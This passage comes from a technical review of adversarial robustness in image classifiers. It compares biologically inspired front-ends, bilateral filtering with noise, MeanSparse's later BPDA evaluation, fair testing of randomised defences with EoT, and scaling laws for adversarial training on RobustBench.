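The same ablations test more directly whether resemblance to V1 brings robustness. Piper and colleagues compared 22 of the models' response properties, such as preferred stripe width, with those of real V1 cells. The full EVNet scored 0.826 for similarity, compared with 0.754 for VOneNet. Removing the M cells or contrast normalisation lowered the score to about 0.77 but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Removing the P cells raised the score to 0.845 but lowered accuracy under attack by 7.1 points, though the loss of colour information also reduced clean accuracy. The EVNet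 was more robust than VOneNet but scored slightly lower on the original measure, explained V1 variance.

Shape bias is another common measure of how closely a network resembles human vision. It uses images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and counts how often the network classifies them by shape instead of texture. People mostly go by shape. Shape bias was 18.8% for ResNet-50, 31.6% for VOneNet and 48.9% for the EVNet, rising along with robustness. But the EVNet without P cells had the highest shape bias, 77.8%, and was the least robust of the variants.

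### Sparse contrast codes and retinal gap junctions

Two other recent front-ends copy only the retina. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, convert an image into local differences in brightness or colour by subtracting blurred copies from it:

z = y − (1/d) · (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d).

Here y is the image, y₁ is the image after one pass of a 3 × 3 averaging filter, y₂ after two passes, and so on. Most values in the result are close to zero, and networks trained on it kept their accuracy when the researchers set the smallest 60% to 70% of the values to zero.

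Stracke and colleagues tested the front-end on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They trained networks on ordinary street scenes and tested them on scenes at night and in bad weather. The front-end generally helped at night, but its average effect across adverse conditions depended on the network. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 23.6% to 34.6% for DeepLabV3+, but fell from 72.0% to at most 68.4% for InternImage, the strongest network. The paper says that contrast codes help across architectures in fog and snow, but two of its five networks did better on ordinary colour images in both conditions.

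Robustness to darkness or fog is different from robustness to attack, and the formula suggests why this front-end may offer little protection against adversarial examples. The subtraction cancels a uniform change in brightness completely, but with d = 5, as in the main experiments, it removes only 2.5% of a fine checkerboard, because each averaging pass leaves just a ninth of the pattern. Setting small values to zero might delete a weak perturbation in a smooth region, but an attacker could put the changes near edges, where the values are too large to be zeroed.

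Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, instead modelled gap junctions, the electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells. The paper appeared in 2026, though its newest reference dates from 2022. Each pixel drives one model cell, whose voltage Vᵢ changes according to

C · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E) + g·Σ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ.

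C is the cell's capacitance, and Iᵢ is the current the pixel produces. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting level E, and the sum moves it towards the voltages of neighbouring cells. The filter therefore smooths the image, more strongly when the conductance g is higher. The classifier receives each cell's peak voltage over 300 simulated milliseconds.

On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 with this filter had 47.52% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.03. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised this to 83.09%. But Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations without the filter and applied it afterwards, so the attack did not account for the defence. When they rewrote the filter as a differentiable network and passed the gradients through it, the robustness disappeared. They suggest that biological vision is safer because the cortex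 sends no gradient signals back to the retina. That does not protect a classifier, because an attacker who knows the filter can calculate its gradients separately.

### Adversarial training also makes networks more like V1

The original correlation could also arise because robustness makes networks resemble V1. The three adversarially trained networks that Dapello and colleagues tested had no special biological design, yet they explained more V1 variance than any of the others. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared adversarially trained and normally trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, using a different set of recordings, from 166 macaque neurons. For both networks, the adversarially trained version predicted the neurons' responses better. Because the architecture was the same, the improvement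 must have come from training. Across 40 networks, robust accuracy and V1 prediction had a correlation of 0.77, close to the earlier figure.

Kong and colleagues suggest that fine detail links the two. They showed the networks stripes of different widths and recorded which width each unit preferred. Normally trained networks had many units that preferred the finest stripes, while macaque V1 has relatively few such cells. Adversarially trained networks came closer to V1, though only slightly. The similarity score rose from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The standard deviations were between 0.03 and 0.04, so the second difference is particularly uncertain.

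Kong and colleagues also tested a theory about how variation in responses is split between coarse and fine features. If the nth largest component of the variation shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), an α below 1 means that fine features carry enough weight for a tiny change in the image to have a large effect. They found an α close to 1 in macaque V1. Adversarial training generally raised α in the networks, but it remained well below 1. Across all 40 networks, the correlation between α and robustness was only 0.36 and depended on the method of analysis.

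A network that ignores fine detail might be both more robust and more like V1, without either property causing the other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because VOneNet became less robust when Dapello and colleagues removed its high-frequency filters. But its clean accuracy fell even more, so those filters carried information the network needed for ordinary classification.

### Robustness and human-like representations

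If adversarial training makes early layers more like V1, it might also make later ones more like human perception. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, looked at how a network's activations change as it watches a video. They built on a 2019 experiment, which found that natural videos follow a straighter path in human perception than in raw pixel values. If xₜ is the network's response to frame t, and v̂ₜ is the direction of the change from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ, the bend at that point is

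cₜ = arccos(v̂ₜ · v̂ₜ₊₁).

The angle is 0° when the response keeps moving in the same direction and 90° when it turns at a right angle. Averaging the angle over the frames gives the curvature of the whole path.

Every adversarially trained image classifier represented videos along straighter paths than its normally trained counterpart, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more also had higher accuracy under one of AutoAttack's attacks. Networks designed to resist ordinary corruptions did not show the same straightening. The effect also did not extend to segmentation and video prediction, where the output has to follow changes from frame to frame.

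Biologically inspired components straightened the representations in a network's early layers, but this effect did not reliably persist in the later ones. A realistic first stage therefore does not ensure that the rest of the network will process images in a human-like way. Adversarial training brought the final representation closer to human perception, as measured by straightness, without any model of the visual system.

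Some evidence also goes against the premise that biological neurons are exceptionally robust. *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations Are Already as Robust as Biological Neural Representations* (2022) describes attacks aimed at the recorded responses of neurons in the primate visual system. The neurons were about as sensitive to these perturbations as adversarially trained networks. People may still be harder to fool than this result suggests, since perception draws on many neurons. But if individual neurons are this sensitive, copying their responses more accurately may add little to the robustness that adversarial training already provides.

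## The case for filtering images and adding noise

VOneNet and the retinal front-ends imitate biology, and in doing so they blur the image or add noise to it. Ordinary image processing can do both without a biological model. A filter might remove a perturbation but keep the object because an object's outline extends over many pixels, while a perturbation can brighten one pixel and darken the next.

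### Gaussian blur and the bilateral filter

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If I(p) is the value at position p, the new value is

I′(p) = (1/W) · Σ I(q)·Gₛ(‖p − q‖), where Gₛ(d) = exp(−d²/2σₛ²).

The sum runs over the pixels q near p, W is the total of the weights, and σₛ sets the width of the blur. When σₛ is one pixel, stripes that alternate at every pixel keep about 1.4% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 73%. The blur nearly erases the finest patterns, but it also softens the object's edges.

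The bilateral filter protects edges by adding a weight for similarity in value:

I′(p) = (1/W) · Σ I(q)·Gₛ(‖p − q‖)·Gᵣ(|I(p) − I(q)|).

Gᵣ has the same form as Gₛ but its own width, σᵣ. A pixel on the far side of an edge has a very different value, so it gets almost no weight.

Suppose a dark region with pixel values of 0.20 meets a bright region with values of 0.80, and an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03, or about 8/255. The table shows the two pixels on each side of the edge. Each filter averages a pixel with its two neighbours, using σₛ = 1 and σᵣ = 0.1.

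| | Dark | Dark, at edge | Bright, at edge | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After the attack | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| After Gaussian blur | 0.203 | 0.362 | 0.638 | 0.797 |
| After bilateral filter | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.800 |

For the dark pixel at the edge, the Gaussian blur gives both neighbours a weight of 0.607, so the result is (0.23 + 0.607 × 0.17 + 0.607 × 0.77) / 2.213 = 0.362. The bilateral filter multiplies the dark neighbour's weight by 0.835 and the bright neighbour's by less than a millionth, so the result is (0.23 + 0.507 × 0.17) / 1.507 = 0.210. Away from the edge, both filters remove nearly all the perturbation. But the Gaussian blur shrinks the step between the regions from 0.60 to 0.28, while the bilateral filter shrinks it only to 0.58.

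The attacker can respond by raising the whole dark region by 0.03. Averaging equal values changes nothing, so both filters leave this perturbation unchanged except at the region's edge. An L∞ budget that allows the alternating pattern also allows this one. Filtering therefore pushes the attacker towards coarser patterns, and it protects the network only to the extent that those patterns are less effective.

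### Blur that increases away from a fixation point

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, because vision is sharpest at the fovea, a small area of the retina. R-Blur, a front-end from 2023, imitates this by blurring the image and fading its colours more strongly with distance from a chosen fixation point. It also adds random noise. In the reported experiments, networks trained on these images were more accurate on attacked and corrupted images than networks trained on the originals.

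The blur protects the image less near the fixation point. If σₛ were half a pixel there, the finest stripes would keep 57% of their contrast. An attacker who knows the fixation point can concentrate the changes around it, where the network also gets its most detailed information. Choosing the point at random makes this harder, but the attacker can then average gradients over many fixation points. Because R-Blur combines blur with noise, a gain from the whole front-end doesn't show that the blur alone helps.

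### The filters that adversarially trained networks learn

If blurring helps, adversarial training might lead a network to blur the image without any special front-end. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, looked for this by comparing normally and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In all three, the first-layer filters looked smoother in the adversarially trained version.

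Chen and colleagues measured the smoothness of filters by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average across all convolutional layers from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 the average rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, so the smoothing there did not extend to the whole network. When they added mild noise to the images, the first-layer outputs of the adversarially trained AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of the normal AlexNet became rougher.

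Adversarial training also made the networks rely more on shape. On images with conflicting shape and texture cues, they classified by shape 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the normally trained versions. A bilateral filter also favours shape, since it flattens texture and preserves outlines.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) propose a different mechanism in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*. They compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with those of normally trained networks of the same architectures. Many first-layer filters in the robust networks computed a weighted sum of the colour channels at a single pixel, without mixing in neighbouring pixels. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, followed by ReLU, act as thresholds that remove small changes. For example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero for both 0.40 and 0.43, so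 a perturbation of 0.03 disappears, but a change from 0.55 to 0.58 passes through in full.

Filters that resembled a Gaussian blur did appear in this comparison, but in the deepest layers of the normally trained networks. The two studies may be compatible, because AlexNet's 11 × 11 first-layer filters can blur over a larger area than 3 × 3 filters can. Together, the studies suggest that robust networks suppress small changes in their early layers, but not that they always do so by blurring.

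### MeanSparse and its later evaluations

MeanSparse (2024) builds such a threshold into a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel, it takes the mean activation μ and a threshold T, and replaces an activation a with

μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and a otherwise.

The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for classifying ordinary images but make up much of an attack. With μ = 1 and T = 0.2, an attacker who moves an activation from 1.05 to 1.15 does not change the output, which is 1 in both cases.

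MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the best networks on CIFAR-10, but the reported gain on ImageNet was only 0.08 points. The operator's output is constant near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. An attacker can get around this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which substitutes a usable slope on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues used this method against filters without a usable derivative.

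RobustBench now lists BPDA results for MeanSparse alongside the AutoAttack results. The table compares them with the best-known robust accuracy of the same networks without MeanSparse, all at 8/255.

| Dataset and base network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
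| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the network does slightly worse against the stronger attack with MeanSparse than without it. One reason could be the jump at the threshold. In the example above, raising an activation by 0.02, from 1.19 to 1.21, raises the output by 0.21, from 1 to 1.21.

The leaderboard's automatic warning flagged none of these results, so it can miss masked gradients. In July 2026, Bunzel still quoted 75.28% for the larger CIFAR-10 network. The strongest network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by best-known accuracy is the one without MeanSparse, at 73.71%.

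### Why noise might complement a filter

An attacker can calculate exactly what a deterministic filter will do to a perturbation, but cannot predict the next draw of random noise. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) argue that noise and filters also protect against differently shaped adversarial regions.

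In their theory, Stalder and colleagues consider all points within a distance r of an image. Some of these points form an adversarial region, where the network gives a wrong label but a person would not. The researchers hold the volume V of this region fixed and ask which shape would defeat each defence.

An ideal filter leaves unaltered images alone and shrinks every deviation from them. For a small perturbation a, its output is approximately x + J·a, where J is the filter's Jacobian. If the filter shrinks a deviation by a factor λ, the attacker needs a perturbation 1/λ times as long to reach the same point. When λ is 0.6, the attacker can reach only adversarial points within 0.6r of the image. A region near the limit r is then harmless, but a thin filament that runs inwards from the limit can still get close enough. If the filament's cross-section has size S, an attack can succeed when

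V ≥ (1 − λ)·r·S.

Noise has the opposite weakness. It moves the image in a random direction after the attacker has chosen the perturbation, so it can easily move the image out of a thin filament but is much less likely to move it out of a thick ball. To defeat both defences, the attacker needs a region that is thick and close to the image, which requires more volume.

This picture is useful, but it does not predict the experimental results well. Real filters do not shrink every deviation. In the edge example, the filter leaves the uniform change intact away from the edge (λ = 1), so it gives no protection there. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every real filter also alters clean images.

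The noise in the experiments is also far larger than the theory allows for. Its standard deviation is 0.18 per colour value, nearly six times a budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR image, this gives the noise an L2 length of about 9.9, while an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The noise therefore moves almost every image far outside the ball that the theory analyses. The theory assumes that there are hardly any adversarial points outside this ball, so nearly every attack should have failed, but many succeeded.

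Noise may instead help by changing what the network learns. In the earlier linear example with weights of 0.01, noise this strong would typically move the score by about 0.10, while an attack at 8/255 would move it by 0.96, so random noise alone could not undo the attack. VOneNet's result also suggests this, because the network kept over half of its gain in robustness after the noise was switched off.

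### Filter and noise without adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues first tested the combination on EfficientNet-B0, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs without adversarial examples. They added the noise and then applied the bilateral filter ten times, in both training and testing. The budget was 0.03 for the L∞ attacks and 0.51 for the L2 attack.

| Front-end | Clean | FGSM | L∞, 10 steps | L∞, 50 steps with EoT | L2 |
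|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

Under the ten-step attack, the filter alone added 0.8 points and the noise alone added 25.3, but together they added 36.3. Stalder and colleagues call this gain supralinear because it is larger than the sum of the two separate gains. They found the same pattern under every other attack in this experiment except the L2 one, and they take it as support for the theory.

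Two copies of the same defence could also produce a supralinear gain, meaning one larger than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose an attack pushes an image 0.5 past the decision boundary, and one defence pulls it back by 0.3. The image is still misclassified, so the defence appears to do nothing. A second identical defence would pull it back by another 0.3, and the image would be classified correctly. When accuracy starts near zero, a supralinear gain is therefore weak evidence that two defences work by different mechanisms.

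The ten-step attack also looks weak, because the network with noise and filtering was more accurate against it (36.5%) than against one-step FGSM (33.9%). The noise cannot be the only cause of this gap, because an adversarially trained network without noise was also more accurate against the ten-step attack (48.1%) than against FGSM (43.7%).

The EoT attack is more informative. It took 50 steps, averaging two gradients at each, and reduced accuracy with both defences to 18.9%, still a large improvement on 0.2%. But two gradients are few. Croce and Hein averaged 20 when they tested randomised defences.

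When Stalder and colleagues applied the filter 50 times at test time, accuracy under EoT rose to 30.8%, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained network. Against the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation, the front-end scored 56.6% and adversarial training scored 20.9%. Applying the filter 50 times might make the network more robust, but a long chain of operations can also weaken the gradients that an attack needs.

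Clean accuracy was 67.9% with noise before filtering, 67.5% with filtering before noise and 68.5% with noise alone. These results give little support to Stalder and colleagues' expectation that filtering after the noise would give better clean accuracy by removing some of it. The filter's edge-preserving weight may be part of the reason. After the noise is added, two neighbouring pixels of the same colour typically differ by about 0.25 in each channel, and with σᵣ at 0.1 or less, the filter preserves much of that difference as if it were an edge.

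They also tested the front-end on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 4/255. The filter alone helped much more there, raising accuracy under EoT from 11.5% to 28.1%. Noise alone raised it to 36.1%, and adding the filter after the noise gave 37.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Filter and noise with adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues then put the front-end before WideResNets with SiLU activations. They trained these networks adversarially at 8/255 with TRADES, adding synthetic images from a diffusion model. In a name such as WideResNet-28-4, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width factor. The table gives results for CIFAR-10.

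| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1M | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| with noise and filter | 1M | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1M | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| with noise and filter | 1M | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, longer training | 20M | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| with noise and filter | 20M | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
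| WideResNet-82-12, earlier result | 150M | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| with noise and filter | 50M | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The best earlier deterministic network in their comparison is the WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71%. They say their largest network is 0.6 points better, with about half the parameters, a third of the training epochs and a sixth of the synthetic images. Their table gives 500 million synthetic images for the earlier network, which would make the last fraction a tenth, but RobustBench lists 300 million, which agrees with a sixth.

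### Which comparison is fair for a randomised defence

The 0.6-point lead was measured with standard AutoAttack, which is a weaker test of a noisy network than of a deterministic one. The attack computes each gradient using one draw of noise, so part of the perturbation suits only that draw. The network draws new noise when it classifies the perturbed image, so that part no longer helps the attack.

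EoT reduces this handicap by averaging gradients over several draws. A deterministic network gives the same gradient every time, so averaging would not change its result. The fair comparison is therefore between the noisy network's 73.00% accuracy under EoT and the deterministic network's 73.71%. The noisy network's 0.6-point lead becomes a 0.7-point deficit, which is still a good result for a network half the size. The smallest network's gain shrinks from 9.0 points to 4.1.

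Even the EoT figure may be too high. Stalder and colleagues do not state how many gradients they averaged in this test, and a larger sample could strengthen the attack. Noise can also bias the figure downward, because AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any attempt produces a wrong label, and a noisy network sometimes mislabels an image by chance. A cleaner test would generate the perturbation with EoT, hold it fixed, and average the network's accuracy over many new draws of noise.

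These difficulties help explain why RobustBench does not rank randomised defences. Its maintainers accept that such defences can substantially improve robustness when they have provable guarantees, but Stalder and colleagues' front-end has none.

The front-end's gain also depends on the baseline. Stalder and colleagues' own WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reached 64.40%, but RobustBench lists 67.31% for a network of the same size trained with the same number of synthetic images. Against that published result, the front-end's gain under EoT is 3.6 points instead of 6.5. The researchers say they could not explain why their baselines fell short of published ones, and suggest that using an exact copy of the original code might improve the front-end's results too.

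They also wrote an attack, TABPDA, on their own defence. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the bilateral filter alone, on the grounds that the noise averages to zero. This only approximates averaging over the noise, because the filter is non-linear and its average output on noisy images differs from its output on the noise-free image. For example, if a ReLU, which is also non-linear, has an input of zero and receives noise of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, its average output is 0.05, but its output without noise is 0.

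On the two smaller architectures, the front-end improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points under TABPDA and three other attacks, each at the standard budget for its norm. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the filter explains part of the larger gains they saw at budgets above 8/255.

### Savings in training computation

The front-end adds almost no computation. Ten passes of the filter take 3.58 million operations on a CIFAR image, while the WideResNet-82-12 takes 51.8 billion. Stalder and colleagues estimate that their networks reach a given robust accuracy with 15% to 50% of the usual training computation. However, that estimate relies on accuracy under standard AutoAttack, and the reduction would be smaller with the lower EoT figures.

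The benefit also shrinks as networks grow. Under standard AutoAttack, the front-end added 9.0 points to the WideResNet-28-4 but only 2.9 to the WideResNet-82-12. Under EoT, the larger network gained 1.6. The comparison for the larger network is less exact because the version with the front-end trained on a third as many synthetic images. Stalder and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be approaching a ceiling, or that large networks with long training learn similar transformations on their own. If the second explanation is right, the front-end would mainly save training time, and its advantage would keep shrinking as training data and compute increase.

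## The case that training data and compute matter more than architecture

If enough training teaches a large network to do what a front-end does, researchers could skip the front-end and rely on training instead. Much of the field has done roughly that. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in 2017 to 71% in 2023. The networks behind this rise were mostly WideResNets, a design from 2016. Researchers made them larger and trained them for longer on more images, but changed little else.

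### Synthetic images from diffusion models

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training benefits from many more. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, can generate them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a newer diffusion model would help more than the one earlier record-holders had used. The newer model was trained only on CIFAR-10 and generated each image for a chosen class, so every image came with a label. The team generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that a normally trained classifier scored highest, which left one million. Training batches mixed 30% real images with 70% synthetic ones.

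The table covers one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An epoch is 50,000 images in every row. The results without synthetic images or with the older generator come from earlier papers.

| Synthetic images | Generator | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1M | Older | 400 | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| 1M | Newer | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
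| 100M | Older | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 5M | Newer | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50M | Newer | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Robust accuracy rose by 13.55 points without any change in depth or width. With one million images and the same batch size and number of epochs, the newer generator added 1.80 points. More images and longer training added another 5.15 points. The best network also trained for ten times as many epochs as the one without synthetic data, so some of the gain came from compute. But longer training on the original images alone tends to cause robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that the synthetic images eliminated this problem, which made the extra compute useful.

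Some of the benefit of synthetic images can come from outside data used to train the generator. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy without synthetic images and 23.40% with images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet. A generator trained on the full ImageNet raised this to 31.30% with the same number of synthetic images and epochs. The CIFAR-10 results do not include this benefit from outside data.

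### Which choices predict robust accuracy

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, activation function (ReLU or GELU), loss, number of attack steps and use of weight averaging. Some runs also included one million synthetic images. They fitted a model to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from these choices. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters. With synthetic data, the loss and weight averaging made less difference, and size made more.

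The activation function was not among the top three predictors, which is evidence against a large effect from switching to GELU. But the experiment tested a narrow range of architectures. All 320 networks had the same basic design, and GELU's maximum curvature is 0.80, far below the 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues recommend. The networks also ranged from 36 million to 266 million parameters, which makes parameter count look more important than it would over a narrower range.

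### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and compute could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the networks' loss on attacked test images:

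L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E remains however large both become. B and E depend on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones:

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

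The best generator had an FID of 1.65, which gives B = 7.53 and E = 0.561. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that robust accuracy was nearly a straight-line function of the loss:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

An infinitely large network with unlimited images from this generator would therefore reach only 83.7% accuracy. Perfect synthetic images, with an FID of 0, would raise the limit to 89.8%. These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives figures about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

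According to the law, WideResNet-70-16 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters, on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger network.

They then used more compute to train their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They trained it on 500 million images, but only 300 million of the synthetic ones were unique, which explains why sources differ on how much data it used. The law predicts a loss of 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695 for this network, or 73.6% accuracy under PGD. Its actual PGD accuracy was about a point higher, perhaps because one in eight of its training images was real.

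### What one more point costs

Training these networks takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the best one.

If researchers divide extra compute sensibly between a larger network and more data, the first two terms of the law both fall in proportion to compute^(−0.117), where 0.117 is 0.24 × 0.23 / (0.24 + 0.23). Accuracy is linear in the loss, so the distance to the 83.7% ceiling shrinks at the same rate. Going from 74% to 75% means shrinking that distance from 9.7 points to 8.7, so compute has to grow by a factor of

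(9.7 / 8.7)^(1/0.117) ≈ 2.5.

By the same calculation, going from 70% to 71% would take 1.9 times the compute, and going from 79% to 80% would take nearly 8 times. Going from 74% to 80% would take more than 3,000 times the compute. A better generator would reduce the compute needed for these steps by raising the ceiling.

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a simpler law, in which accuracy is proportional to compute^0.01. Under this law, raising accuracy from 74% to 75% takes about four times the compute. But they give the exponent to only one significant figure, and rounding alone means the multiple could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 15. They also used at most one million synthetic images, which may be why extra compute helped less. Their formula sets no upper limit on accuracy, so it cannot hold indefinitely.

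### Why the ceiling may be near 90%

Some attacked images may no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their research group classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. On average, the members gave the original label for about 64% of them. If people would correctly classify all the images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the law's 89.8%.

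Bartoldson and colleagues then used GPT-4 as a fourth judge and classed 727 images as invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

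RobustBench's budgets are meant to be too small to change an image's true label. If these judgements are right, however, an attack at 8/255 can obscure or change what about 7% of CIFAR-10's test images show, and no architecture could be expected to recover the original labels of those images reliably. This part of the ceiling would then come from the benchmark.

The human estimate of 90% is rough, and its close match with the law's ceiling may be partly luck. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they misclassified some of the unaltered images, which are only 32 pixels wide. The attack also targeted the network, not the people. The law's ceiling depends on the formula, and a second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to more of their data has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8%.

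### RobustBench in 2026

The 73.71% network from 2024 still has the highest robust accuracy under the strongest known attacks on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, because a stronger attack brought MeanSparse's score down from 75.28%. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, none of the 98 defended networks on that track was from after 2024.

Clean accuracy has not fallen as robustness has risen over this period. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, compared with 87.49% for all 98. The best normally trained network is still almost six points higher, at 99.50%. The lack of newer entries fits the law's prediction that each further point takes more resources, but researchers may also have lost interest in the benchmark or stopped submitting to it.

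### What the scaling results leave open

Wang et al. and Bartoldson et al. used SiLU, a smooth activation function, in every network they trained. Their results include whatever SiLU contributes, and neither group measured what ReLU would have achieved with the same data and compute. On ImageNet, Xie et al.'s EfficientNet-L1 also combined SiLU with scale. Results from the largest networks therefore do not show that scale works without architectural improvements.

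WideResNet's dominance may also be specific to small images. Of the 30 ImageNet networks Bunzel surveyed, the most accurate on clean images, at 81.48%, is a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) with a modified first block.

Direct changes to WideResNet have produced small gains at the top of the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a redesigned WideResNet-70-16 that raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. This 0.38-point gain is far smaller than the 13.55-point difference in the synthetic-data comparison, and it comes from a single pair of networks. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller WideResNet five times, the standard deviation of its robust accuracy was 0.12 points, so chance could account for some of the gain. But if all of it is real, the scaling law implies that the old design would need about 30% more training compute to match it, which would make the redesign worthwhile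 even if scaling could eventually close the gap.

Scale alone might never reach human performance in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect synthetic data. That is roughly 700 million times the compute for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. They conclude that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures. Their scaling law describes only WideResNets, so a different design could have a smaller constant, a faster rate of improvement or a lower minimum loss.

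### Whether architectural gains shrink as training grows

Architectural changes have tended to improve robustness less in larger networks. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues gained 9.3 points by replacing ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50, but only 4.9 in a scaled-up version. In CIFAR-10 tests by Dai and colleagues and by Singla and colleagues, changing the activation function also helped less in larger networks.

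More data and longer training have not had the same effect. Dai and colleagues' PSSiLU barely beat ReLU on ResNet-18 without synthetic images but gained 4.54 points with them, so extra data made the activation function more useful. On WideResNet-28-10, Stalder and colleagues' noise-and-filter front-end beat Wang and colleagues' published networks under EoT by 3.9 points after 400 epochs with one million synthetic images, and still by 3.6 points after 2,400 epochs with 20 million.

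The front-end's gain shrank on the largest network, and Stalder and colleagues fitted lines to robust accuracy against training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 4.21 points for earlier networks and 3.25 for networks with the front-end. If both lines continued, they would meet at about 88%, well above what any network has reached so far. However, the difference between the slopes is less than twice its uncertainty. The fit also uses standard AutoAttack, which overstates the accuracy of a noisy network.

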